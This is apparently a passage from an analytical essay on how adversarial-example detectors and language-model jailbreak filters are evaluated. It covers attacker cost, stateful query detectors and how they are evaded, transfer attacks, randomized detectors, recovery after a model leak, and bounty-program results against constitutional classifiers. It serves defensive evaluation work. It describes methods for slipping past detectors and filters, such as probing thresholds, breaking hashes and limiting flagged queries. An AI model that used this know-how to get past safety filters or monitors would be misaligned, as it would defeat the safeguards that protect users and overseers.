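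When only the c/p term remains, the success rate p has to be extremely low before it matters. At 0.72 seconds per attempt, a success takes 72 seconds on average if p is 1 percent and two hours if p is 0.01 percent. For it to take a full day, p would have to be one in 120,000. Starting from an attack that always works, the defender would have to halve the success rate about 17 times to reach that level. Cryptographers achieve this kind of growth by making the key longer, since each additional bit doubles the number of keys to try, but no one has found a comparable method for detectors.

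Private testing is less reliable when the attacker cannot control exactly what reaches the classifier. A sticker on a road sign may pass on the attacker's computer but fail on the road, where a moving camera captures it from changing angles and in changing light. A detector that makes random choices also keeps the attacker from knowing the result for certain in advance.

### Choosing an input or altering a given one

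Miller and colleagues describe two ways an altered image can reach a classifier. The attacker may supply the image, picking any picture from a private collection and altering it, or may be a "man in the middle" who intercepts an honest person's image and alters it before passing it on. They use this distinction to argue that robust classification is often pointless, since only the attacker benefits from a correct label on an image the attacker supplied. The distinction matters at least as much for the attacker's cost.

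Suppose an attacker who supplies the images wants ten that get past ADA, and any ten will do. At a 25 percent success rate, altering and testing about 40 images should be enough, which takes about half a minute at 0.72 seconds each. A man-in-the-middle attacker has to work with the images someone else sends. If 1,000 arrive and the attack works on a quarter of them, the other 750 get through with their correct labels. Repeating the same search on one of those 750 will usually fail, although a better search might succeed.

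If a better detector lowered the success rate from 25 to 5 percent, the source would need about 14 seconds per success instead of about 3, and the man in the middle would lose four out of every five successes. A lower success rate therefore does little for a defender who faces only sources, but a defender who worries about particular images, such as a given patient's scan, gains almost in proportion to the reduction.

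Private testing also helps the man in the middle, but in a more limited way. He can check each altered image before passing it on, and forward the original if the altered version fails. This removes the risk of detection but doesn't make the remaining images any easier to attack.

The protection also depends on how many successes the man in the middle needs. If the attack on each intercepted image has an independent 25 percent chance of success, a burglar who needs a door camera to misread any one of ten frames has a 94 percent chance of succeeding. A burglar who needs to stay invisible to the camera in all ten frames has a chance of about one in a million.

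Computing time can be an obstacle for a man in the middle, because it delays the image, but not for an attacker who supplies the image and can prepare it in advance. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces about 22 frames in the 0.72 seconds that one attack takes. With more machines, a man in the middle could work on several frames at once, but each frame would still arrive late, and the delay might reveal the attack.

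Miller and colleagues point out that standard encryption between sender and classifier would defeat the interception of digital images. The defender may therefore not need a detector in the digital setting where a lower success rate protects most. Encryption cannot protect a physical object, and the 2017 paper by Miller's group counts a person who defaces a road sign as a man in the middle. That person cannot choose a different scene but can prepare the sticker in advance.

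Many attackers fall between the two cases. A malware author needs a working program but can write it in many ways and test each version. A low success rate per version matters less when the author can produce many versions with little effort.

### Whether distortion is a cost

Carlini and Wagner graded detectors mainly by how much distortion they forced the attacker to add. But even dropout randomization required an L2 distance of only 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, that is a change of about 0.02 per value, or five steps on the 8-bit scale, which a viewer would probably miss.

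A visible change doesn't hinder an attacker if nobody looks at the image. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that researchers usually focus on tiny changes but seldom identify a realistic attacker who has to keep a change too small to notice. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over without computing anything. They think a study should start with what a particular attacker wants and can do, and derive the permitted changes from that.

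As Miller and colleagues argue, the attacker may still have to keep changes small to get past a detector. If that is the only reason to keep them small, distortion should not be counted as a separate difficulty for the attacker, because the success rate already reflects its effect. Counting it again would make the detector look better than it is. An evaluation that reports both "only 25 percent of attacks succeed" and "attackers must make larger changes" may be describing one benefit twice.

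Distortion limits an attacker whose purpose depends on the input staying recognizable or functional. Someone who posts a banned video wants viewers to enjoy it, and a fraudster's altered cheque has to look right to a bank clerk. Distortion ruins such an attack only above a certain limit, so a defense that raises the average distortion from a tenth of that limit to half of it achieves nothing.

### Detectors that remember earlier queries

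An attacker without a copy of the classifier has to learn about it through queries, which the defender can monitor. In a typical attack, the attacker submits an image, looks at the answer, changes the image slightly and submits it again. This can take tens of thousands of queries, most of them nearly identical. A stateful detector stores past queries and raises an alarm when new ones resemble them too closely.

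*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) measures the cost of evading its detector by the number of accounts the attacker loses. The defender closes an account at each detection, so this number equals the number of detections before the first successful attack. Accounts are a better unit than distortion or computing time because they have a price. The defender can also raise that price without improving the detector, for example by asking for a credit card or proof of identity.

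Their detector cleared its memory after each detection. According to *Blacklight* (2020), which presents a competing design, the detector therefore caught only a small share of an attack's queries, and a persistent attacker with several accounts could get past it. Blacklight instead converts small pieces of each image into short codes, or hashes, and compares them with the hashes of all earlier queries from every account.

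In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) found an easy way around Blacklight. Changing one randomly chosen pixel in each piece of the image was usually enough to stop the hashes from matching. They also found that Blacklight, at its recommended settings, raised an alarm for nearly all of 200 sequences of ordinary surveillance footage, because successive frames look alike.

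Their own detector first looks for similar queries, using a method with some secret randomness, and then examines how the classifier's confidence changes from one query to the next. The confidence tends to drift during an attack because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, but it did not drift in the surveillance footage they tested. The detector flagged none of the footage and identified attacks after an average of about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

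Without a defense, two standard attacks needed roughly 20,000 to 35,000 queries. If an attacker lost an account every 20 queries, 20,000 queries would use up 1,000 accounts. At ten cents per account, each adversarial example would cost $100, far more than the fraction of a cent that ADA adds. If each account required a passport, the attack would be impractical for almost anyone.

Lee's team also tested attacks that first probe the detector to learn how different successive queries must be, then add enough noise to stay below its threshold. On ImageNet, such attacks beat Blacklight in 35 and 55 percent of cases, with an average of about 23,000 and 41,000 queries per success. None beat the similarity stage of the new detector within 50,000 queries. But the test used only 20 images from each dataset, and with no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about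 14 percent. The new detector's false alarm rate is also unclear. Lee and colleagues report an average of 6 percent on ImageNet, but they define it in one place as the share of legitimate queries that are flagged and in another as the share of flagged queries that are legitimate. On a busy service, the first definition would mean a great many false alarms and the second very few.

Counting all queries equally can misstate the attacker's cost. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) consider systems that filter harmful material, where a query flagged as bad may lead to slower service or a suspended account. They designed attacks that make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, though some need many more queries in total. Suppose an ordinary query costs a tenth of a cent and a flagged one costs ten cents. An attack with 5,000 ordinary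 and 5,000 flagged queries costs $505. One with 29,000 ordinary and 1,000 flagged queries costs only $129, even though it makes three times as many queries.

None of this affects a white-box attacker. Chen and colleagues call their approach "not feasible in the white-box threat model", because the defender cannot see what the attacker computes offline. The attacker may generate 50,000 failed candidates on their own machine, but the deployed system receives only the one that works. The query history therefore has no trace of the search, and the detector by Lee's team needs at least 15 similar queries before it examines the classifier's confidence.

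An attacker without a copy of the classifier may be able to make one by training a substitute on the classifier's outputs. Stateful detectors can make this more expensive too. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) cites a defense that can force an attacker to use as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. But the attacker pays for those accounts once and can then use the copy for any number of attacks. At ten cents per account, the 65 accounts would add less than a tenth of a cent to the cost of each of 10,000 attacks.

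The copy is imperfect, so the attacker still faces some of the risk. When Miller and colleagues attacked a substitute for a classifier of CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, 56 percent of the attacks that aimed at a particular wrong label also worked on the original. A copy of the classifier also lacks the detector. To keep attackers from learning how the detector responds, Miller and colleagues advise against returning "don't know" for a flagged input if the attacker might see the answer. The system would have to return an ordinary label and alert only the operator. An honest user whose image triggers a false alarm would then also get an ordinary label, with no warning that the image was flagged.

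## How realistic an attacker with full knowledge is

Miller and colleagues want to hide a detector's alarms because they think the detector itself can stay secret. If they are right, few attackers will have the full knowledge that Carlini and Wagner assume in their test, and results against less informed attackers matter more than that test suggests.

### The insider argument

Miller and colleagues accept that an attacker may know the classifier. The best type of classifier for a task is often common knowledge, and an attacker with good data can train a similar one or learn the original by querying it. They think an attacker is less likely to know the detector. Researchers have proposed many detectors without settling on a standard, so it would be hard to guess which one is in use. If the system never reveals its alarms, the attacker can't learn about the detector from queries either. Full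 knowledge of the system, including the detector's threshold, would have to come from an insider.

They argue that nobody should expect a detector to defeat an insider, because organizations have other safeguards, such as limiting access to people who need it and monitoring those people for suspicious behaviour. A white-box attack should therefore face all of these safeguards together. To test a detector alone, they prefer an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector, which they consider fairer and "arguably quite realistic".

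The detector ADA models the activity that clean images produce in the classifier. An attacker who has the classifier and similar images can build nearly the same detector from the published method, without an insider's help. The defender can still keep secret the decision to use ADA and the exact threshold. An attacker can allow for an unknown threshold by aiming for a score well below any plausible one.

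Alarms are also hard to hide if the defender acts on them. Miller and colleagues suggest blocking the attacker, asking for further authentication, or having a self-driving car pull over and stop. An attacker would notice any of these. Miller and colleagues claim that detection has an advantage over robust classification because somebody can respond to an alarm, but a defender who hides every alarm loses much of that advantage.

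Outsiders can also steal a detector. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) lists unpatched software, deceptive emails to employees, tampered software updates and leaks through hardware among the ways into a server that runs a model. The detector has to check every input, so it often runs on the same server as the classifier, and a thief can copy both. The paper describes server breaches as common but model leaks as uncommon. An attacker doesn't need to break in if the detector is part of a phone app or a car, because anyone who buys the product can take it apart.

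### What kind of secret a detector is

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key remains secret. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the same advice for computer systems in 1975. Secrecy should rest on the key because it is short, random and easy to change, whereas many people have to know the design, and replacing it is slow and expensive.

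Kerckhoffs's principle therefore allows secrets and does not by itself refute Miller's argument. It matters whether the hidden part of a detector works like a key. A secret choice among 20 published detectors amounts to a key of just over four bits (log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3), which is far too short. An attacker could try to design one image that passes all 20.

A detector's trained parameters are more like a cipher key, since there may be millions of them. But a key must be exact to decrypt anything, while an attacker may need only an approximate copy of the detector. Whether keeping the parameters secret offers any protection depends on how often images that pass the copy also pass the original.

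Secrecy also makes a detector harder to test, because few people can examine the code. The defender has to rely on the designers, whose own tests have a bad record, or on a few trusted outsiders.

### Knowing a detector and controlling it

An insider who can change the deployed system doesn't need an adversarial example, because he can switch the detector off. Miller and colleagues are right that no detector can stop this person. A thief who has only copied the files knows just as much about the detector but can't change the deployed system, so the detector still checks any image he submits. A white-box test measures how well the detector does against this second attacker.

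The difference between knowledge and control is greatest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. If the developer includes a detector, a user can delete the code that calls it. The detector's detection rate, however high, doesn't apply to this user because the detector never receives the input.

An attacker can remove the detector from his own copy of a model, but this helps him only if he wants the model's output. Someone who makes forged videos with a face-swapping program can delete any check built into it, but he has no control over the detector on a site that scans uploads for forgeries. A copy of that detector would let him test videos offline, though he would still have to get a video past the one on the site. A detection rate is therefore meaningful only for a detector that runs on a machine the attacker doesn't control.

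### Whether attacks transfer between detectors

Miller and colleagues support their preferred test by claiming that "no one has shown there is high transferability of a surrogate defense" (a substitute detector). But Carlini and Wagner had reported high transfer rates two years earlier, in the study that Miller and colleagues criticize.

For most of these tests, Carlini and Wagner split the training images in two and trained one system on each part. They made adversarial examples with full access to one system, then tried them on the other. The table gives the results, all on MNIST.

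| Detector | Attacker's substitute | Result against the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network (Metzen) | Trained on the other half of the data | 84% success, or 98% with 28% more distortion |
| Extra label (Grosse) | Trained on the other half of the data | 98% success, with 4% more distortion than without the defense |
| Kernel density (Feinman) | Built from 5% of the training data | Succeeded with no more distortion than the white-box attack |
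| Dropout randomization (Feinman) | Trained on a different subset | 90% success, or 98% with 15% more distortion |

The test on Metzen's detector comes closest to the scenario that Miller and colleagues prefer, because the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector's parameters. Keeping those parameters secret stopped about one attack in six, and those attacks also succeeded once the attacker accepted slightly larger changes to the input.

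The attacker in these tests always knew which type of detector to imitate. Carlini and Wagner did not test an attacker who builds a substitute kernel density detector when the defender uses another type, so their results disprove Miller's claim only for an attacker who knows the type. These results also come from MNIST. Transfer is harder on CIFAR-10, where Carlini and Wagner found that adversarial perturbations had to be about four times as large to transfer as to fool one known network.

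Transfer is also harder when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. In the CIFAR-100 test by Miller and colleagues, more than 80 percent of the images fooled the original classifier, but only 56 percent were given the label the attacker chose. An attacker who needs a specific label and must also get past an unknown detector may do even worse.

Some later results support relying on secrecy, such as those for the prime-number detector by Kaul's team. Its secret bits are more like a real key than ordinary trained parameters are, because the defender chooses them at random and can replace them. But only the detector's own designers have tested it with adaptive attacks.

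### The case for testing transfer directly

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), by Serrano, Umlil and Thomas of the French technology company Thales, argues that evaluations should concentrate on transfer attacks. They consider white-box attacks "largely unrealistic" because a deployed system rarely exposes its parameters, and they say attacks that rely on many queries are often impractical too. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares an image on a substitute model, which requires no access to the target, and submits it only once.

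Serrano and colleagues study detectors that classify pictures of faces as genuine or forged. The detector is itself the classifier under attack, so the attacker has to change only one decision. They trained five detectors of different designs on the same collection of videos, FaceForensics++, and allowed L∞ changes of up to 9/255. The table shows how often attacked images fooled the detector they were made for and how often they fooled the other four.

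| Attack | Same detector | Different detector |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient steps (PGD) | 99.6% | 89.8% |
| Single gradient step (FGSM) | 71.7% | 56.5% |
| Pixel and frequency attack (FPBA) | 85.8% | 59.9% |

Hiding the design from the attacker therefore gained the defender only ten percentage points against the strongest attack. In one respect, this is better evidence of transfer than Carlini and Wagner's, because the attacker had the wrong design and not just different training data. But the attacker did not have to pass a second check, which might have made transfer harder.

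Serrano and colleagues also report PGD success rates of 65 to 67 percent on images from a second collection, Celeb-DF-V2. They present this as a test of an attacker with different data, but they seem to have changed only the test images and kept all the detectors trained on the first collection. Even without an attack, the detectors did worse on the second collection, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80 instead of 0.95. The success rate counts every attacked image that a detector gets wrong, so it probably includes many that the detector would have gotten wrong without the attack.

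Transfer tests can reveal a weakness that a narrower test misses. After Serrano and colleagues retrained each detector on all three attacks, attacks generated using an undefended detector of the same design succeeded 1.1 percent of the time, while those generated using other designs succeeded 20.1 percent of the time. Retraining on attacks from all five designs raised the first rate to 5.2 percent and lowered the second to 6.2 percent.

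Serrano and colleagues call the first case white-box, but this is misleading for the retrained detectors, because the attacker had the detector from before retraining and did not adapt to the new one. An attacker with access to the retrained detector would probably have succeeded much more often than 1.1 percent of the time.

A transfer test cannot replace a white-box test, because its result depends on which substitute models the testers tried. A white-box attacker can use any adversarial image made with a substitute and can also search for better ones, so the best white-box attack succeeds at least as often as any transfer attack. Reporting both success rates would show an operator how much of the protection depends on secrecy and would disappear after a leak.

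### Choosing a detector at random

Miller and colleagues' second reply to the white-box test is that a defender can set up several detectors and choose one at random for each input, for example by using the computer's clock. Even an insider would then not know which detector will check the next image. A clock is a poor source of randomness because the attacker decides when to submit, but better sources are easy to find. Miller and colleagues admit that the attacker can keep submitting images until one meets a detector it can pass, but they count this as an increase in the work factor.

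How large an increase depends on how many of the detectors an image can pass. Let q be the share of the detectors that accept the attacker's image. Each submission passes with probability q, so the chance that at least one of n submissions passes is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Detectors that accept the image | 1 submission | 10 submissions | 32 submissions | 100 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 32 | 3% | 27% | 64% | 96% |
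| 1 in 5 | 20% | 89% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 27 in 32 | 84% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The last row shows the expected result if attacks transferred between the detectors as often as they do between the two copies of Metzen's detector. Choosing a detector at random would then stop fewer than one in six first attempts. Carlini and Wagner considered randomization the most promising direction for future work, provided someone finds a way to eliminate transfer.

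Even in the first row, choosing a detector at random for each input has a drawback for the defender, because the attacker can keep resubmitting the same image. An image that only one of the 32 detectors accepts has a 1 in 32 chance of passing on each try. If the defender instead picked one detector in secret and kept it, the image would have the same chance on the first try, but if it failed once it would always fail.

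The benefit comes from the attacker's failed attempts. The attacker can learn q by testing privately but can't predict the result of a particular submission. An image that one detector in 32 accepts will fail 31 times on average before it passes. If the attacker loses an account worth ten cents with every failure, a success costs $3.10, but if failures cost nothing, having to make 32 submissions is hardly an obstacle.

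A defender could also run all 32 detectors on every input and reject anything that any of them flags. Resubmitting the same image would then be useless, and the attacker would have to find one that passes every detector. But if each detector wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate images, independently of the others, the system would wrongly flag about 28 percent of them, compared with 1 percent when it picks one detector at random.

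*RAID* (Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2020) describes a detector that uses random selection. The defender discards the half of the classifier's units whose average activity differs least between clean and attacked images, then picks 64 of the rest at random. A second, simple classifier is trained to tell clean images from attacked ones by the activity of those 64 units. In the pooled version, the defender trains 32 such detectors on different random selections and uses a randomly chosen one for each image.

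Pooling did almost no harm to detection, since the pooled version's area under the ROC curve was always within 0.01 of a single detector's. The underlying detector, however, had a serious false-alarm problem. When Eniser and colleagues trained it on six attacks at once, it caught 99 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 images but also flagged 34 percent of legitimate ones.

They argue that an attacker who knows the method cannot realistically defeat the whole pool, because the pool can be as large as the defender likes and can mix different kinds of classifier, and because an image that passes one detector may be unable to pass another that looks at different units. They call this protection a "theoretical benefit".

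The size of the pool is the weakest of these reasons. An attacker only has to defeat enough detectors to make q large, and can work on a random sample of the pool. The attack that defeated dropout used this approach, even though dropout has an enormous number of random variants.

The third reason depends on how different the detectors are. The MNIST network has 320 units, so each detector uses 64 from a set of about 160, and two detectors share about 26 units on average. The CIFAR-10 network has 2,208 units, and two detectors share fewer than four on average, so its pool of detectors is much more varied. But all the detectors take their input from the same network processing the same image, and all were trained on the same attacks. If an attacker finds an image that produces ordinary-looking activity throughout the network, it makes little difference which 64 units the detector uses.

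Miller and colleagues themselves report a disappointing result for a related defense, which added random noise to the parameters of a simple classifier to keep attackers from learning them through queries. On some datasets, this reduced the success rate of later evasion attacks only from 80 to 65 percent. Miller and colleagues explain that every random version had to remain accurate, so the attacker still received mostly correct labels and could train a good substitute. A pool of detectors has the same problem, since every detector has to accept nearly all legitimate images and reject the same kinds of attack.

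### Recovering after a leak

Shan and colleagues assume that a determined attacker will eventually steal the model. They ask how many times its owner can replace a stolen model before attacks made on the stolen versions also work on the new one. Their defense relies on keeping the version in use secret rather than the design, in line with Kerckhoffs's recommendation. The attacker in their tests knows the whole method and has every leaked version with its filter, as well as 10 percent of the original training data, but does not have the version in use.

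Retraining the same network would not be enough, because attacks made for the old version transfer too well to the new one. The Neo system therefore makes versions that differ in a controlled way and looks for signs that an image was made to attack an old version.

1. The owner adds unrelated images, made by an image generator, to the training data for each label. One version might learn that a certain kind of generated image counts as a "dog", and the next version learns something else. This lowers accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point.
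2. After a leak, the owner withdraws the stolen version and starts using a new one.
3. A filter runs each input through the new version and all the leaked ones. It takes the new version's answer and computes the loss of each version for that answer, which is −log of the probability that the version assigns to it.
4. If the new version's loss exceeds that of any leaked version by more than a threshold, the filter rejects the input.

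Suppose the new version gives the label "dog" a probability of 40 percent for an image, and a leaked version gives it 99.9 percent. The losses are about 0.92 and 0.001, a difference of about 0.92. For an ordinary photograph of a dog, both versions might give about 98 percent, so the difference is close to zero. The filter works because an image that an attacker optimizes on the leaked version usually fits that version particularly well.

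Shan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on this difference for attacks that transfer. They treat both versions as linear classifiers near the attacked image, with the same slope and different offsets. The proof explains why the filter can work but does not guarantee that the filter will catch every attack on a real network.

Without the filter, about 87 percent of attacks on a leaked version also worked on its replacement. After a single leak, the filter caught at least 98.9 percent of attacks while flagging 1 percent of legitimate images, though these attackers had not adapted to it. Keeping the current version secret therefore helped far more here than in Carlini and Wagner's tests, where it helped little, because Neo's designers deliberately made the versions differ and could compare each input with the models the attacker had used.

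An attacker who steals several versions can look for images that fool all of them, and such images fit each version less closely. On CIFAR-10, the typical difference in loss between a leaked version and the new one fell from 1.62 after one leak to 0.60 after seven. After one leak, the leaked version typically gave the wrong label about five times the probability that the new version did. After seven, it gave less than twice the probability.

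Shan and colleagues count a recovery as successful if at most 20 percent of attacks succeed against the new version. The table shows the average number of leaks the owner could recover from when the filter is set to flag 5 percent of legitimate images. In the last column, the attacker tries to make each stolen version forget its generated images, trains it on new ones, and attacks the result.

| Task | PGD | Carlini–Wagner attack | PGD on altered versions |
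|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| Skin cancer images | 7.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Face recognition | 7.9 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet | 7.5 | 9.6 | 6.2 |

Older methods that train models to resist each other's attacks survived 1.8 leaks at most. Neo also did better against the Carlini–Wagner attack than against PGD, although Carlini–Wagner is usually stronger, because Carlini–Wagner images fit the stolen versions of the model more tightly. Neo still survived about four leaks when the threshold was set so high that the filter flagged no legitimate images.

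The filter is weakest against images that fit the stolen versions well enough to fool the new one but not well enough to look suspicious. In one adaptive attack, Shan and colleagues estimated the filter's threshold through queries and moved each image away from its best position by the corresponding amount. Fewer than 36 percent of the images still fooled the new version, and 37 percent of those escaped the filter, so the effective success rate was at most about 13 percent.

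Shan and colleagues designed all seven adaptive attacks on Neo themselves, and they expect someone to find better ones. Neo also gets slower with each leak, because every input has to pass through all the old versions. After seven leaks, a CIFAR-10 prediction took 35 milliseconds instead of 5. The filter contains the old versions, so a thief who first breaks in after several leaks gets all the old versions at once.

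Each of Neo's replacements is weaker than the one before, whereas a new cipher key restores full security no matter how many earlier keys the enemy has. Neo might protect an owner for seven years if leaks happen once a year, but for little more than half a year if they happen every month. The owner also has to notice each theft. Until then, the attacker has the running version and its filter, and is a full white-box attacker.

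## How language-model filters are judged

Companies that sell access to language models use filters to stop people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. They run these filters on their own servers, so an attacker can normally only send requests and see the responses. Published evaluations therefore rarely involve white-box attacks, and instead report hours of expert work, number of attempts and prize money.

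### What the filters examine

Developers first train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of wording such a request so that the model answers anyway. A filter is a separate classifier meant to catch the jailbreaks that work on the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two such filters built at Anthropic. The input filter examines the whole request before the model answers. The output filter updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. The researchers trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The list allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. To cover a new danger, the developer extends the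 list and retrains the filters.

An answer can look harmless by itself but dangerous next to the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also at Anthropic, therefore replaced the two filters with one that examines the question and answer together. Their final system works in three steps:

1. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activity in the model's own layers as it writes. The model has already calculated this activity, so the probe costs almost nothing.
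2. If the probe's score passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a small language model. This happens to about 5.5 percent of traffic.
3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's score and refuses if the total is too high.

The system refuses 0.05 percent of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that reach the second classifier. The first threshold can be low because an exchange that crosses it only uses some extra computing time.

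OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Astra, the first model the company rates as a critical cybersecurity risk. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous field, and a slower language model then decides whether the answer breaks the rules.

### Attacks without a distance limit

The effective success rate applies to these filters too, because a jailbreak has to work on the model and get past the filters. Sharma's team measured both outcomes on a random tenth of the prompts from their testing program. Without filters, 14 percent of the prompts produced a harmful answer. The input filter reduced this to 2 percent, and using both filters reduced it to 0.5 percent, which means they stopped about 96 percent of the attempts that would otherwise have worked.

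Attack strength has no equivalent for language-model filters. A chatbot user can send any text of any length and has no original to stay close to, so Tramèr's theorem, which depends on the distance from an original, does not apply.

An attacker needs a useful answer, and jailbreaks often make answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally answered 74.2 percent correctly, but only 49 percent under one jailbreak and 32.3 percent under the other. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent. The difference between the two jailbreaks worries Cunningham's team because it suggests attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

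Unlike an image classifier's answer, which is either right or wrong, a written answer can be more or less harmful. Sharma's team had a model without safeguards answer each test question and listed the key facts in its answers. Another language model then counted how many of these facts a jailbroken answer contained. The number of successful attacks depends heavily on how much detail an answer needs to count as a success. Of 113 reports that testers submitted, nine answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of the unprotected model. When Sharma's team required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five.

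A jailbreaker can choose the wording but usually needs answers to particular questions. Evaluations therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work on all or nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Sharma's most successful tester got fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions across all attempts. If a weapons project needed ten answers and each had an independent 60 percent chance, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6 percent. This estimate understates the attacker's chances, since a real attacker could keep working on the missing answers or look for them elsewhere.

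### Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype of their filters, and about 183 actively took part. The testers knew the system's general design and could win up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of the unprotected model's. Testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and none succeeded on all ten.

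This prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so it was unusable as a product. Sharma's team built another version, for chemical weapons, that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent, but they tested it only with automated attacks. The paper's abstract gives the prototype's testing hours and the chemical-weapons version's low refusal rate a few lines apart. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's full list of subjects, the filters refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

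Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that someone found a universal jailbreak of the first-generation classifiers in one of the company's bounty programs. Cunningham's team then compared four designs, starting with its own version of the original pair of classifiers. Testers queried each system through an interface and could win top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000 for a jailbreak that worked on eight questions. To count as a "high-risk" success, a jailbreak had to get answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

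| System | High-risk successes | Universal jailbreaks by bounty testers | Traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small filter, then larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then filter | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

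The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. Anthropic estimates that the last system would add about 1 percent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The evidence that the last system is also the hardest to defeat is much weaker, because it rests on a single high-risk jailbreak. If the system were as vulnerable as the first, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, but they would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the third, they would have found one or none almost half the time. Both calculations treat the queries as independent, which they aren't. The conditions also changed between tests. For the last two systems, Cunningham's team replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize and gave testers sample questions with the grading lists.

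The zeros in the table apply only to the bounty testers. Cunningham's team report in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks of the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop, measured from the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper. The drop from the first system in the table is about a third, and the second and third systems refused even less. Still, 0.05 percent is very low by the standards of image detectors. If one query in 10,000 were an attack and the filter caught every attack, it would refuse five queries per attack, four of them false alarms. The earlier figure for an image detector with a 1 percent false positive rate was 100 false alarms per attack.

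### What an hour of testing measures

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak. If every hour had the same chance of success, this would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate higher than about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. But the chance depends on the tester. A specialist may find in a day something that a hundred amateurs would never find, so we can conclude little from the total unless we know who the testers were.

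Average discovery times can understate the effort needed to find a jailbreak because they leave out everyone who tried and failed. The four universal jailbreaks of the first system took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own estimates. The only high-risk jailbreak of the last system took its finder 30 hours, but all testers together spent 1,736. An attacker as skilled as the finder might expect to spend about 30 hours, while a company that hired testers at random would have to plan for a total closer to 1,736.

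Prize money is also an uncertain guide to what a determined attacker would spend. Sharma's program paid out $95,000, or about $20 for each estimated hour of work. Most participants presumably earned nothing, and Sharma and colleagues concede that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. An unclaimed $15,000 prize suggests that a universal jailbreak was hard for these testers to find, but a criminal group or a government might consider that sum a small expense.

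### Fewer successes on a fixed test set

Automated tests are easier to repeat than bounty programs, since the developer can run the same prompts against every new version. In one such test, Sharma's filters for chemical weapons reduced the attacks' success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The test included 5,681 attempts based on techniques that the team had kept out of the training data, and no single technique got the model to answer all ten questions. But nobody had designed the attacks against the finished filters. The 4.4 percent is also an average over prompts, and an attacker who learns which prompts work can use only those.

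OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI ran this set on the models without their filters, so the figures measure only the models' own refusals. The comparison also puts the predecessor at a disadvantage, because automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. To check that Astra had not simply learned to recognize one attacker's style, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

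The system card also describes a stricter test, in which an automated attacker can adapt to the model's answers. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This comes closer to measuring what an attacker with time to spare can achieve, because such an attacker needs only one success.

A test set also needs harmless requests. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organization, tested Astra, with its safeguards active, on requests it had sorted into harmful and benign. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the harmful requests and 4.7 percent of the benign ones, compared with 66.2 percent and 1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates come from biology questions chosen for the test, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05 percent, which is a share of all traffic. The 17 percent of harmful requests that Astra did not refuse may also differ in how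 dangerous they are, since SecureBio noted in its earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers a model gives vary in risk.

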